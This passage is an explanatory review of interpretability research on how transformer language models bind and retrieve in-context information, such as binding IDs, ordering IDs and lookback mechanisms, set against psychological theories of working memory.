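# Evidence for working-memory-like mechanisms in transformer language models

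## Working memory in people and the places a transformer can keep information

Language models are neural networks that continue a text one small piece at a time. Almost all of them use the transformer, a design from 2017. They can answer questions about facts that appear only in the text they are processing. In an example from *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023), Alice lives in the capital of France, Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the question is which city Bob lives in. The answer, Bangkok, draws on two kinds of information. The model learned in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, which is general knowledge. The link between Bob and Thailand holds only in this text, and the next text may pair him with France.

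The network therefore needs a temporary record of who lives where between the sentence about Bob and the answer. Feng and Steinhardt point out that this record must be in the activations, the numbers the network computes afresh for each text. It can't be in the weights, the numbers set during training, because they are the same whichever country Bob lives in. People keep temporary records too, and psychologists call the system that does this working memory. Whether a transformer has anything that deserves the same name depends on what the term means in psychology and on where a transformer can keep information.

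### Working memory in psychology

Someone who multiplies 17 by 6 in their head has to remember 60 while working out 42, then add the two and keep only the result, 102. *The Relation Between Attention and Memory* (Cowan, Bao and colleagues, 2023) defines working memory as the mental components that keep a limited amount of information temporarily accessible for whatever a person is doing. Definitions vary, and a review by Nelson Cowan found nine of them, according to the Psychonomic Society's *#whatWM? e pluribus unum*. The sense that matters for language models is the limited capacity to keep a few items available, update them and use them in a current task.

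The best-known figure for the limit is seven, from George Miller's 1956 work. Miller counted in chunks, which are groups that a person handles as one unit. The letters B, B and C make three chunks, or one for somebody who knows the broadcaster. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, treats seven as a rough estimate and gathers evidence for a smaller limit of three to five chunks. Even that number varies with the material and the test. *Expanded taxonomies* and textbooks usually give it as about four, but *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* stresses that measured capacity is not fixed.

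Researchers have long disputed why working memory is limited at all. On the slot account, memory has a fixed number of places, about four. A person remembers an item well if it gets a place and otherwise has to guess. On the resource account, people can store any number of items, but the items share a fixed supply of something (neural signal, in some versions), so each added item makes the others less precise. Bays, Schneegans and colleagues (2024), in *Representation and computation in visual working memory*, favour the resource account for vision. Their main evidence against the original slot models is that people's memories already become noisier when the number of items goes from one to two, well below the supposed limit. Defenders of slots have since allowed for noise inside each slot, or let one item fill several. Bays and colleagues argue that the newest versions keep little of the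 original idea except an upper limit on the number of items, and that the data do not require that limit.

According to the interference account, people fail to recall items because the items disturb one another, not because they fade on their own or memory runs out of room. Oberauer, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2012) built a neural network based on this account in *Modeling working memory*. The network links each item to a marker for its position in the list. Because the markers overlap and all the links are superimposed in the same store, each marker retrieves its own item along with traces of the neighbouring items.

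In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) showed participants word lists of varying length and then asked them to recall a randomly chosen word from the list. They made more errors on longer lists, but the wrong answers were mostly other words from the same list and very rarely words from outside it. In the opening example of Alice and Bob, the equivalent error would be to say that Bob lives in Paris. Oberauer analysed the answers with two measurement models, one with all-or-none memory states and one with continuous strengths, to separate memory for the words from memory for their places. Longer lists impaired only memory for the places.

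Oberauer, Farrell and colleagues (2016), in *What Limits Working Memory Capacity?*, compared the main explanations against a common set of findings: memory gets worse with more items, distracting tasks before the test impair it, and scores on different working-memory tests correlate. They judged decay, the idea that memories fade within seconds unless a person rehearses them, untenable at least for verbal material. They found the resource account, in which they include slots as the discrete variant, tenable but hard to reconcile with several findings. In their view, interference also has problems but fits the findings best. The disagreement with Bays and colleagues probably comes partly from the data, since Bays and colleagues use data on how precisely people reproduce visual features, while much of the earlier review covers word lists and distractor tasks.

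Other research attributes part of the limit on working memory to the way memory is controlled, that is, to learning what to let in and what to read out. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (Soni, Traylor and colleagues, 2026) describes this for models of the brain.

These accounts are useful for studying transformers because they predict different failures. If memory has slots, performance should stay steady up to some number of items and then drop. If items share a limited resource, the model should recall each one a little less precisely as the number of items grows. If items interfere with each other, the model should mistake one item in the text for another.

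### Neighbouring kinds of memory

Short-term storage means holding information briefly, whether or not one does anything with it. According to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, it lasts about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses, and Baddeley and Hitch later recast it as working memory to stress that people actively manipulate the contents. Cowan and colleagues do not distinguish between the two, while other psychologists reserve "working memory" for the part that depends on attention. The distinction is useful for language models because repeating a name from earlier in the text is evidence of storage at most, and updating and using the stored information each require separate evidence.

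Episodic memory is a person's long-term record of particular events. Soni and colleagues note that it has a high capacity. It keeps the history, while working memory has to supply the current state. If Bob moves from Thailand to Peru, an episodic record should contain both countries, but answering where he lives now requires only Peru, and Thailand could cause an error. Other researchers have compared the way a transformer stores and looks up context to episodic memory. The comparison seems good at first, because the model keeps the sentence about Thailand after the move.

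The weights are closest to semantic memory, the long-term knowledge of facts such as which city is the capital of Thailand. They do not change while an ordinary model answers questions. Answering the question about Bob uses both the weights and the temporary record, so a test of working memory needs questions that cannot be answered from the weights alone.

### How a transformer processes a text

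The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Each layer of the network reads the stream's current value and adds its result to it. The 15 models that Gong (2026) examined in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* have between 6 and 48 layers.

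Each layer normally has attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, followed by a feed-forward block, also called an MLP, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to choose the next token.

Attention heads are the only route by which one position can affect another, so anything that resembles memory for earlier text has to pass through them. At each position a head multiplies the residual stream by three matrices from training and obtains three vectors:

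- the query, which the head uses to search for relevant positions;
- the key, which the head compares with queries from this position and later ones;
- the value, which holds the content that the head will pass on.

The head at the current position compares its query with the key of every position up to and including its own. It turns the results into weights that sum to one and takes the weighted average of the values. In symbols, for a query q, keys kⱼ and values vⱼ:

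aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ / √d)

output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

Here q·kⱼ is the dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way, and d is the number of entries in a key. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and dividing by √d keeps them in a moderate range. The first line is the softmax function. A final matrix converts the output into a form the head can add to the residual stream.

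A small example with invented numbers shows the steps. The text has three tokens, France, Thailand and Bob, and the head is computing its output at Bob. The query is (1, 2, 0, 1), so d is 4 and √d is 2.

| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by √d | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.114 | (1, 0) |
| Thailand | (0, 2, 0, 2) | 6 | 3 | 0.844 | (0, 1) |
| Bob | (0, 0, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | (0, 0) |

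The exponentials of 1, 3 and 0 are 2.718, 20.086 and 1, which add up to 23.804. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives weights of 0.114 for France, 0.844 for Thailand and 0.042 for the third item. The output is 0.114 × (1, 0) + 0.844 × (0, 1) + 0.042 × (0, 0), or (0.114, 0.844), which is mostly Thailand's value with some of France's.

The attention weights sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others. If France's dot product were 5 instead of 2, Thailand's weight would fall from 0.84 to 0.60, even though Thailand's own dot product had not changed. Gong shows that if K other positions all score at least Δ below the target, the target receives a weight of at least 1/(1 + Ke^−Δ). By this bound, guaranteeing the target 90% of the weight takes a gap of about 2.9 when there are two other positions and about 9.1 when there are a thousand.

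The example also assumes that the key at Thailand matches a query from Bob, even though the word Thailand has no obvious connection to Bob. For the two to match in a real model, earlier layers must have added information to the residual streams that links them.

### What the model keeps, and the full-access puzzle

Later text cannot change the keys and values of earlier positions, so the software that runs the model can compute them once and store them in the key-value cache. The cache has entries for every earlier position in every layer, so it grows with the text. But the residual stream at each position has a fixed width, and any information the model uses to choose the next token must reach the one at the last position.

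Cached information can't move from a later layer to an earlier one. A head in layer 10 reads keys and values computed from the residual stream as it entered layer 10 at earlier positions. If the network doesn't determine that Bob lives in Bangkok until layer 30, layer 10 at the next position can't read that result from the cache.

Human working memory has to hold things that are no longer in front of the person, whereas a transformer has the whole text available at every step, as long as it fits into the context window (the maximum length the model accepts) and the software does not discard parts of the cache. Soni and colleagues chose transformers for their study because such a model has no meaningful storage limit, so any difficulty must have another source. The main puzzle is that language models still get worse as the memory load rises, for instance on the N-back task, in which the model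 must judge whether each item in a sequence matches the one N places earlier. Gong concludes that the limit has to arise when the model retrieves an earlier item and uses it to decide.

That still leaves several possibilities. An attention head may put its weight on the wrong position, or it may find the right one while content from other items also affects the decision. The vector at one position may be too narrow to hold everything the task requires, or the model may never have learned a good procedure for handling many items. Full access is also limited to what the cache holds, which is what each layer computed for each token when the token was processed. If no layer recorded that Bob goes with Thailand, a later position has to work it out from what the cache does contain.

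Text that the model writes joins the context and is processed like the user's text. If the model writes that Bob lives in Bangkok, that line enters at the first layer and gets its own keys and values, so layer 10 can then use a conclusion reached at layer 30. Written text thus acts as an external store, like a notepad. An experiment on memory inside the network has to rule out or account for this store, because a model that rereads a list it wrote may need to carry very little in its activations. Gong's test measures the model's preference between two answer symbols directly after each letter, which gives the model no chance to write notes.

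### How researchers test what a component does

Researchers read or change a network's activations to find out where it stores a piece of information and whether it uses that information, because they cannot tell either from its right and wrong answers.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some fact from a model's activations. Gong, for example, trained one on the residual stream to tell whether a repeated letter had appeared at the right distance or a wrong one. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form that later parts of the network could read, but not that they read it. Gong's probes distinguished the two kinds of trial almost perfectly, while the models' own answers barely did.

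Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures how much performance falls. Gong replaced the outputs of the ten most important heads with their averages over many inputs, which removes their information about the current input. Performance fell in 42 of 43 combinations of model and load, while ablating ten random heads from the same layers made no difference. An ablation that does no harm is harder to interpret, because another component may do the same job. Ablating the identified heads reduced performance less in Gong's larger models than in the small ones, which suggests that the function is spread across more heads in the larger models.

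Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Feng and Steinhardt proceed in four steps:

1. They run the model on one text and record the activations.
2. They run it on a second text with different people and countries.
3. They copy the activations at one position, say that of the first country, from the second run into the first.
4. They ask about each person and compare the answers with what either text would give.

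If the second text has Italy in place of France and the answer about Alice changes from Paris to Rome, the activations at the swapped position carry the country. If no answer changes, the position plays no part in this task. Feng and Steinhardt leave the activations at later context positions unchanged during the swap, so their result is about where the model stores a fact, not how it came to store it there. Patching can also measure how much a component matters. When Gong copied the output of a single head between two runs with opposite correct answers, this restored between 16% and 73% of the difference, depending on the model.

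Path patching replaces activations only along the connection between particular components. Soni and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences in which each symbol comes with an instruction to store or ignore it. When they gave one stored symbol the key vectors of an ignored one but left its value vectors unchanged, attention moved away from the stored symbol. Replacing the whole residual stream at that position would have changed both the keys and the values, so the researchers could not have traced the effect to the keys.

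## Binding ID vectors: how a model marks which items belong together

When a text describes two or more things of the same kind, a language model has to track which details belong to which thing. This is called the binding problem. For example, if Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand, the model must represent which name goes with which country, as well as the names and countries themselves. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that language models do this with binding IDs, internal tags that do not depend on the content of the items. Items that belong together carry the same tag, so the model can find Bob's country by finding the country with Bob's tag.

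### The hypothesis in four steps

In this work the "entity" is the item that the question names, here a person, and the "attribute" is the item that the model has to find, here a country. According to the hypothesis, the model does the following:

1. It makes an abstract tag for each pair in the text. The first pair gets tag 0 and the second gets tag 1, whatever the names and countries are.
2. It adds the tag to the activations at the entity.
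3. It adds the same tag to the activations at the attribute.
4. When a question names an entity, it retrieves the attribute with the matching tag.

The content and the tag are supposed to be the only things in these activations that affect the answer. For an entity e and an attribute a in pair number k, the activations are then

Γₑ(e, k) = fₑ(e) + bₑ(k)

Γₐ(a, k) = fₐ(a) + bₐ(k)

The f vectors represent content, such as Bob or Thailand, and the b vectors are the tags. Each tag has one form on entities, bₑ(k), and another on attributes, bₐ(k). The two forms can differ, as long as the model has learned that bₑ(1) goes with bₐ(1).

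The table applies the formulas to the example. The last column shows what happens if a researcher swaps the two countries' tags and changes nothing else.

| Word | Activations | After exchanging the countries' tags |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | fₑ(Alice) + bₑ(0) | fₑ(Alice) + bₑ(0) |
| France | fₐ(France) + bₐ(0) | fₐ(France) + bₐ(1) |
| Bob | fₑ(Bob) + bₑ(1) | fₑ(Bob) + bₑ(1) |
| Thailand | fₐ(Thailand) + bₐ(1) | fₐ(Thailand) + bₐ(0) |

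In the middle column, Bob and Thailand both have tag 1, so the model retrieves Thailand and uses its general knowledge to answer Bangkok. In the last column, tag 1 is on France, so the model should answer that Bob lives in Paris, although the text still pairs him with Thailand.

A researcher needs the tags to make this exchange, but the model only produces the sum of content and tag. Feng and Steinhardt therefore estimated the difference between the tags by averaging the activations at the second country over many texts and subtracting the average at the first country. The countries vary from text to text, so their content cancels out, leaving Δₐ(1) = bₐ(1) − bₐ(0). Adding this difference to France's activation, fₐ(France) + bₐ(0), gives fₐ(France) + bₐ(1). Subtracting it from Thailand's activation gives Thailand tag 0. The same procedure works for the names.

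### Tests on LLaMA-30B

Most of the experiments used LLaMA-30B, a model with about 30 billion parameters, and texts with two people and two countries.

If the hypothesis is right, replacing one item's activations should not disturb the rest, a property Feng and Steinhardt call factorizability. In the earlier patching example, Italy and France each come first in their own text, so both carry tag 0. The swap should therefore change the answer about Alice, while the answer about Bob remains Bangkok. The model's answers followed this pattern whether the researchers replaced names or countries. When they replaced both the name and the country of a pair, the new name retrieved the new country. Asking about the original name then produced roughly equal probabilities for all candidate answers, which makes sense if that name no longer has a tag in the stored activations.

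A second prediction of tag matching is position independence, meaning that it should not matter where in the text the tagged activations are. This can be tested in LLaMA because the model applies position information inside each attention layer instead of adding it to the residual stream at the start, so researchers can change an activation's apparent position without changing its content. Feng and Steinhardt moved the two names past each other step by step until they had traded places, then did the same with the countries. If position carried the binding, a full exchange would have reversed the answers. Moving the names had almost no effect, while moving the countries gradually made the later country slightly more probable, whichever person the question named.

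The researchers regard this effect as a bias towards later text, and they correct for it in their accuracy measure by subtracting the median score of each answer slot. The correction seems fair, because a preference that is the same for both questions carries no information about which country is Bob's.

The most direct test is the exchange of tags shown in the table above. The researchers estimated the differences from 500 samples. They also repeated each change with vectors of the same length in random directions. Accuracy here means agreement with the original text.

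| Tags exchanged | Question about first person | Question about second person | First person, random vectors | Second person, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Names only | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Guessing between two answers would give an accuracy of about 0.5, so an accuracy near zero means the model consistently gave the other person's city. The last row rules out the possibility that the added vectors just damaged the activations, because a second change would be unlikely to repair the damage. The random vectors show that the direction of the change matters, not just its size.

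The altered binding also carries over into further reasoning. In a harder task for LLaMA-65B, the text gives Elizabeth's country, and the question adds a favourite colour for the resident of each of several cities. To name Elizabeth's favourite colour, the model has to get from her country to its capital, then to the colour. Accuracy was 0.73 and 0.79 for the two people in the text, fell to between 0.24 and 0.28 when the researchers swapped the tags on one side, and returned to 0.71 and 0.77 when they swapped them on both. Later steps of the computation therefore use the result of the match, which goes beyond repeating a stored word.

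The method also worked for groups of three. Using sentences such as "Carol from Italy likes arts", the researchers held one of the three items fixed, named the second and asked for the third. In all six arrangements, accuracy was at most 0.03 after a one-sided exchange and at least 0.99 after a two-sided one.

All these experiments concern stored tags. They do not show how earlier layers create a tag or which attention heads compare the tags later.

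### Which vectors can serve as tags

A tag could be one of a fixed set of symbols, like a letter, or a point in a continuous space. Feng and Steinhardt tested this with LLaMA-13B. They first gave both pairs the same tag, which reduced accuracy to chance, and then added new vectors made by mixing the differences for the second and third tags in various proportions, some negative. Accuracy stayed near 50% if the two pairs' new tags were close together. If the tags were far apart, the model could again tell the pairs apart, even with tags it would not normally produce for those pairs.

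The tags that work fill a continuous subspace, a small set of directions within the larger space of possible activations. How well a tag works depends on its distance from the other tags in use. This affects how many pairs a model can hold, because only so many tags can fit in a limited region and still be far enough apart.

The model seems to use the same subspace for different kinds of text. In texts with three people and three countries, the researchers replaced the tag differences with differences estimated from another task. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.33.

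| Source of the tag differences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same task | 0.88 |
| All names listed first, then all countries | 0.87 |
| People and the foods they like | 0.80 |
| Colours and shapes | 0.71 |
| People and short biographies | 0.47 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |
| No difference put back | 0.30 |

The second row is evidence that the tag does more than mark words in the same sentence. The main task can't show this, because each name there shares a sentence with its country. In the second row's task, a single sentence lists both groups and pairs them with the word "respectively", and tags from this task worked almost as well in the main task as the main task's own. The weak result for biographies probably has to do with their length, since each one runs over many tokens and the method changes the activations at a single place.

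Swapping tags worked better in larger models. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model of two families, LLaMA and Pythia, and concluded that representations can become more orderly as models grow. They also suggested that models may have a subspace dedicated to binding across tasks, and the transfer results are consistent with this.

### Direct binding

Models can also link items without binding IDs. Feng and Steinhardt found this in a multiple-choice task that gives the options before the question. The text might assign the letter C to "Negative" and A to "Positive", then present a film review for the model to classify by letter. LLaMA-30B couldn't do the task in this unusual order, but tulu-13b, which had additional training on instructions, could.

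The researchers prepared a second text with the two letters swapped and copied activations from it into the first. Copying the activations at "ative", the last piece of the word "Negative", and at the white space after it was enough to switch almost all the answers. These tokens are identical in both texts. Under the binding ID hypothesis, copying their activations should have changed nothing, because "Negative" belongs to the first pair in both texts and would carry the same tag. The activations at these tokens must therefore contain the letter itself.

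Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding. It stores the partner's identity at the item itself, whereas a binding ID requires two steps, from the item to the tag and from the tag to the partner. A transformer can build this record easily, because an attention head at the option can copy information from the letter just before it. The experiments do not explain why the model binds directly in this task and not in the others. They do show that a correct answer about who owns what is no evidence for binding IDs, since another mechanism can produce the same answer.

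### An abstract symbol or a code for order

In the texts above, the first pair always has tag 0 and the second always has tag 1. The tag could be an arbitrary symbol that keeps the pairs apart, or it could record their order. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found evidence that the tag records order, and they call it an ordering ID.

One study used texts that describe seven objects in seven boxes and end with a question about what one of the boxes contains. The researchers collected the activations at the box's name in the question from 1,000 such texts and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the boxes' activations fell along one of the main directions in the order the boxes appeared in the text, regardless of their names and contents.

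Dai and colleagues then shifted the activations along this direction in equal steps. One of their texts lists coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, and the question asks what is in the first box, which contains coffee. The model answered stone after one step, map after two and three, and string, watch and meat after four, five and six. It never answered coat. The researchers explain the repeated map and the missing coat by the code being continuous. Each place in the list covers a range of values, so a step of fixed size can stay within one range or skip the next. This agrees with the earlier finding that a model confuses tags that lie close together.

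Items later in a list are usually also farther from the start of the text, so the direction might have represented token position rather than list order. To separate the two, the researchers put filler phrases of different lengths before the list, which shifted every later token without changing the order of the boxes. Values along the direction correlated strongly with a box's place in the list and hardly at all with filler length.

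In another control, Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts so that objects and boxes appeared in the same order but were no longer related. The apple, for example, was in one place and Box E somewhere else. Their order codes still matched almost as well as before, so the direction encodes mainly the order of mention, not whether the text links the two items. A model that only matched order codes would pair unrelated items, so something else must represent the relation. The researchers also acknowledge that they examined activations in the question, not in the context where the pairs are stored. They inferred the change of tag only from the model's answers.

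Two later papers address parts of this gap. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts with several facts about each person. For example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin, so Berlin belongs to person 2 and relation 2. The researchers could read both numbers from the activations at words like Berlin in the context, using two to five directions in the middle layers of Llama3-8B-Instruct. Plotted on two of these directions, the activations form a grid with one cell for each combination of person and relation. When the researchers moved Berlin's activations across the grid, the model's score for Berlin as the answer was highest in Berlin's own cell and fell smoothly around it. Disturbing the activations along random directions had little or no effect on accuracy.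 The tag in these texts therefore has one part for the person and another for the relation, which the simple order code left out.

The models tested in Zhou's *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) seem to number facts rather than people. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. Zhou compared the model's state after a question about Carol with typical states for each place in a list. The state was closer to the one for second place (Carol's fact) than to the one for third place (her name) in 99.2% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B and in 96.2% for both Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

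Zhou also measured how the state changes when a question switches from one fact to another. Zhou averaged this change over many texts and added the average to a question in a new text with four facts. If all texts share one order code, the answer should switch to the corresponding fact in the new text. Qwen's answer switched as predicted 84.1% of the time, Gemma's 53.9% and Llama's 36.2%, while random vectors produced the switch at most 0.01% of the time. When Zhou instead added the change measured in the new text, the success rate was above 90% in all three models. Since this kind of edit works in Llama, Llama's low figure with the averaged change means that a code shared by all texts explains only part of how the model finds a fact.

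The evidence favours order as the source of the tags, at least for short lists in artificial texts. This is compatible with position independence, because a model can number the pairs as it processes them and store the numbers with the items, so that moving the items later does not change the numbers. An order code is also abstract in the way the hypothesis requires, since it is the same for any names and countries. However, it is not an arbitrary symbol, because a pair's tag seems to depend on its place in the text. The matching step may be more flexible than the numbering, since Feng and Steinhardt's mixed vectors worked as tags even though no pair in a normal text would have received them.

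Such tags resemble the overlapping place markers in the model of human memory by Oberauer, Lewandowsky and colleagues. If the tags record only order, they aren't enough to track changes. When Bob moves from Thailand to Peru, they show which statement came first, but the language model needs another rule to prefer the later one.

### Symbols for roles in a pattern

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a related mechanism in a task without people or places. The model sees two complete examples of a pattern and has to finish a third. With the pattern ABA, the examples might be "cat lamp cat" and "tree sock tree", and the model should complete "pen fish" with "pen". With ABB, the answer is "fish". The words are random, so the model can't rely on familiar associations. Llama3-70B got 95% right.

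The researchers traced the solution through three groups of attention heads:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the words within an example and replace each word with a code for its role, A or B.
- Symbolic induction heads, in intermediate layers, use the sequence of roles in the examples to predict which role comes next.
- Retrieval heads, in later layers, fetch the word that has this role in the unfinished example.

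To find the first two groups of heads, Yang and colleagues patched activations between texts in which the same word had different roles. Patching the output of these heads moved the model's answer towards the one expected from the other pattern. Removing the most important heads in any group quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. As a control, they removed the least important heads in the same layers, and had to remove almost all the heads to get the same effect.

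Activations for the same role resembled each other across different words, but the codes were not perfectly abstract because they kept traces of the particular word. The researchers therefore describe the mechanism as an approximate version of symbol processing. They also hypothesise that position helps form the symbols, with the first-stage heads passing on a word's place within its example rather than the word itself. As with binding IDs, the model seems to get a content-free label from the arrangement of the text.

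### What makes binding emerge in training

Training must produce binding IDs, because nobody programs them into a language model. Zhou followed this process in versions of OLMo-2-7B saved during training. At 5 billion tokens, the model's state after a question depended on the person named. By 42 billion tokens, that state depended on the order of the facts, although the model still answered only about half the questions correctly.

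The transformer's design may explain why symbolic mechanisms emerge, because its separation of keys and queries from values resembles a symbol that points to a stored item. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested this explanation against another, the diversity of the training data. They trained small networks from scratch, first on the ABA and ABB patterns. Their main measure was the flip rate, which is how often the network gave the other pattern's answer after they replaced the average activation for one role with that for the other. A high rate indicates that the network uses a code for the role that works with any tokens.

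For transformers the size of GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers, the flip rate depended strongly on the data:

- With 200 different training examples it was near 0%, and with 100,000 it reached 100%.
- With a vocabulary of 50 tokens it was 0%, with 100 tokens 5%, and from 500 tokens upwards close to 100%.
- With 100 tokens and ten patterns instead of two, it rose from 5% to 95%.
- When every token had only one possible role during training, it fell from 98% to near 0%.

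The networks with small vocabularies still solved the task, so good performance did not require a symbolic mechanism. Li and Webb measured these rates when a network first reached high accuracy. When they kept training the networks with 50 or 100 tokens well past that point, the flip rate eventually rose sharply in those networks too.

Changing the architecture made much less difference. A transformer with identical projections for keys, queries and values still reached a flip rate of 100%, and one that compared keys and queries with a small learned network instead of a dot product reached about 90%. A multilayer perceptron, which has no attention and receives the whole sequence as one long vector, reached 100% in all five runs, although it took roughly 40,000 training steps to learn the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

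A second set of experiments tested binding itself. Each sequence contained two pairs and a query, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct answer is "tall". The real sequences used arbitrary tokens in new pairings. Li and Webb averaged the network's state at the query over many sequences whose query came from the first pair, did the same for the second pair, and swapped the two averages. They estimated the averages from half the entities and tested them on the other half. A flip means the network outputs the other pair's attribute.

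| Condition | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 100% |
| Every token only an entity or only an attribute in training | 44% |
| Vocabulary of 5 tokens | 23% |

The rate was at or near its maximum with larger vocabularies. The 44% figure is harder to interpret than the others because the researchers tested this condition by reversing the roles of the tokens, and some of the loss may come from networks that could no longer do the task at all.

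This exchange is also a weaker test of binding IDs than the one on LLaMA-30B. Feng and Steinhardt changed the tags on stored names and countries separately and showed that two changes cancel each other. Li and Webb changed only the state at the query, in sequences with two pairs in fixed places, so a network that represents only "first pair" or "second pair" there would pass the test. Further analyses showed that two heads in the transformer's first layer carry this information independently of the particular tokens. Li and Webb say that how the multilayer perceptron does it is still unknown. Their networks are also tiny by current standards, and a large model trained on mixed text may acquire binding in another way.

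Even so, the results are evidence against the view that a network needs a component designed for binding before it can relate items to each other. Ordinary training on varied data was enough, and attention was not necessary. A model may still use a subspace mainly for tags, as the transfer results for LLaMA-30B suggest, but it would have learned to do so.

The multilayer perceptron also shows why binding alone is poor evidence of memory. It passes the same test as the transformer, even though it receives all five tokens at once and has no earlier state to preserve. In a language model, the key-value cache holds the names and countries until the question comes, and the tags determine which of them the model treats as partners. Finding binding IDs therefore shows how the stored information is organised. Separate experiments are needed to test whether the model can update that information and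 whether it can hold only a limited amount.

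## How a model looks up the partner of a queried item

Binding IDs and ordering IDs mark which items belong together, but to answer a question, the model must also find the marked words again. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how models do this when answering questions about characters' beliefs in short stories. They found the same pattern at several points in the computation and named it the lookback.

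### The parts of a lookback

A lookback copies one piece of information to two places, so that an attention head can later match the copies. Prakash and colleagues name its parts as follows:

- The source reference is the information that the model copies, such as the ordering ID of a character.
- The address is a copy that the model stores at a word it may need later.
- The payload is the information beside the address that the model will fetch.
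- The pointer is a copy at a later token, where the model needs the payload.

At the later token, an attention head computes its query from the pointer. At the stored word, the address contributes to the key and the payload contributes to the value. If the pointer and the address come from the same source reference, the query matches the key and the head carries the payload to the later token. The pointer and the address don't have to be identical, as long as they match after the head applies its query and key matrices.

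The researchers also suggest why training might produce this arrangement. A model processes a story before the question, so it can't yet select the fact it will need. It can label the facts and leave them where they are, instead of computing the answer to every possible question in advance.

In one of the stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither knows what the other is doing. The question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model finds the answer in five steps:

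1. It gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first container and beer is the first drink.
2. It copies the IDs of Bob and the bottle to the token "beer", where they form an address. In the same way, the IDs of Carla and the cup form an address at "coffee".
3. When the question names Bob and the bottle, it copies their IDs to the last token, where they form a pointer.
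4. In the binding lookback, this pointer matches the address at "beer" and fetches the payload, which is the ID "first drink".
5. In the answer lookback, "first drink" becomes the pointer. It matches the ID stored at "beer" and fetches the word itself.

For the question "What does Bob believe the cup contains?", the pointer combines the first character (Bob) with the second container (the cup). Neither drink has that address, and the correct answer under the task's instructions is "unknown".

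### Patching the pointers and addresses

The researchers wrote their own stories because existing tests of reasoning about beliefs seldom let them change one element without changing others. They filled templates from lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 states, which here are drinks. Of the 15 models they tried, only Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct got more than 80% right both with and without sentences about who can see whom. Each patching experiment used 80 pairs of stories that the model answered correctly. The layer numbers below are for Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

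One experiment distinguishes a pointer to the answer from the answer itself. In the original story, the correct answer is coffee, the second drink. A second story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, and its correct answer is tea, the first drink. The researchers copied the activations at the last token from the second story into the original. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered tea in all 80 cases, so by then the last token held the word itself. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered beer, which is wrong for both stories. A pointer explains this result, because the copied activations encoded "first drink", which is beer in the original story.

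Prakash and colleagues tested the addresses using two versions of a story whose sentences were in opposite order. They patched the activations at the two drinks so that each word stayed the same but took its ordering information from the other version. The model then gave the other drink as its answer, most reliably when they patched between layers 33 and 38.

The researchers also patched the characters and containers, where the source references are. Patching between layers 20 and 34 changed the answer to the other drink, but only if they held the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the answer stayed the same, as one would expect if the model copies both the address and the pointer from the same source, since changing the source changes both and they still match.

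A third lookback appears when the story adds that one character can observe the other. Prakash and colleagues call the reference in this case a visibility ID. Patching the sentence about who can see whom changed the answer between layers 10 and 23, and patching the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch alone changed the answer, but both together did. A single patch in those layers changes only the address or only the pointer, so the two no longer match. The researchers did not establish what this lookback fetches, though they think it is the ordering ID of the observed character.

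The other two models gave similar results. On BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories, Llama-3-70B-Instruct again had a pointer and then an answer at the last token, in similar layers to before but in different subspaces. The researchers regard this evidence as preliminary. They also tested Qwen with three characters, three objects and three states, and found the same two lookbacks. None of the models could reliably handle three characters who observe each other.

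All these patches change the residual stream, so they show where a pointer is but do not directly show that attention heads use it as a query. Prakash and colleagues compared the pointer's subspace with the heads' query matrices and found that they align closely in later layers, which is indirect evidence that the heads use it this way. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes an internal switch between a character's belief and the real state of things. It reports no test on queries and keys, so it leaves open whether the switch is the lookback's pointer.

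*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports such a test in a vision-language model that had to look up a letter in an image. Replacing only the queries of 32 attention heads redirected the model to the intended letter in 74.0% of cases, while replacing those of 32 random heads from the same layers never did. This supports the proposed role of the pointer, though for places in an image rather than words in a story.

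### Three cues for finding the same item

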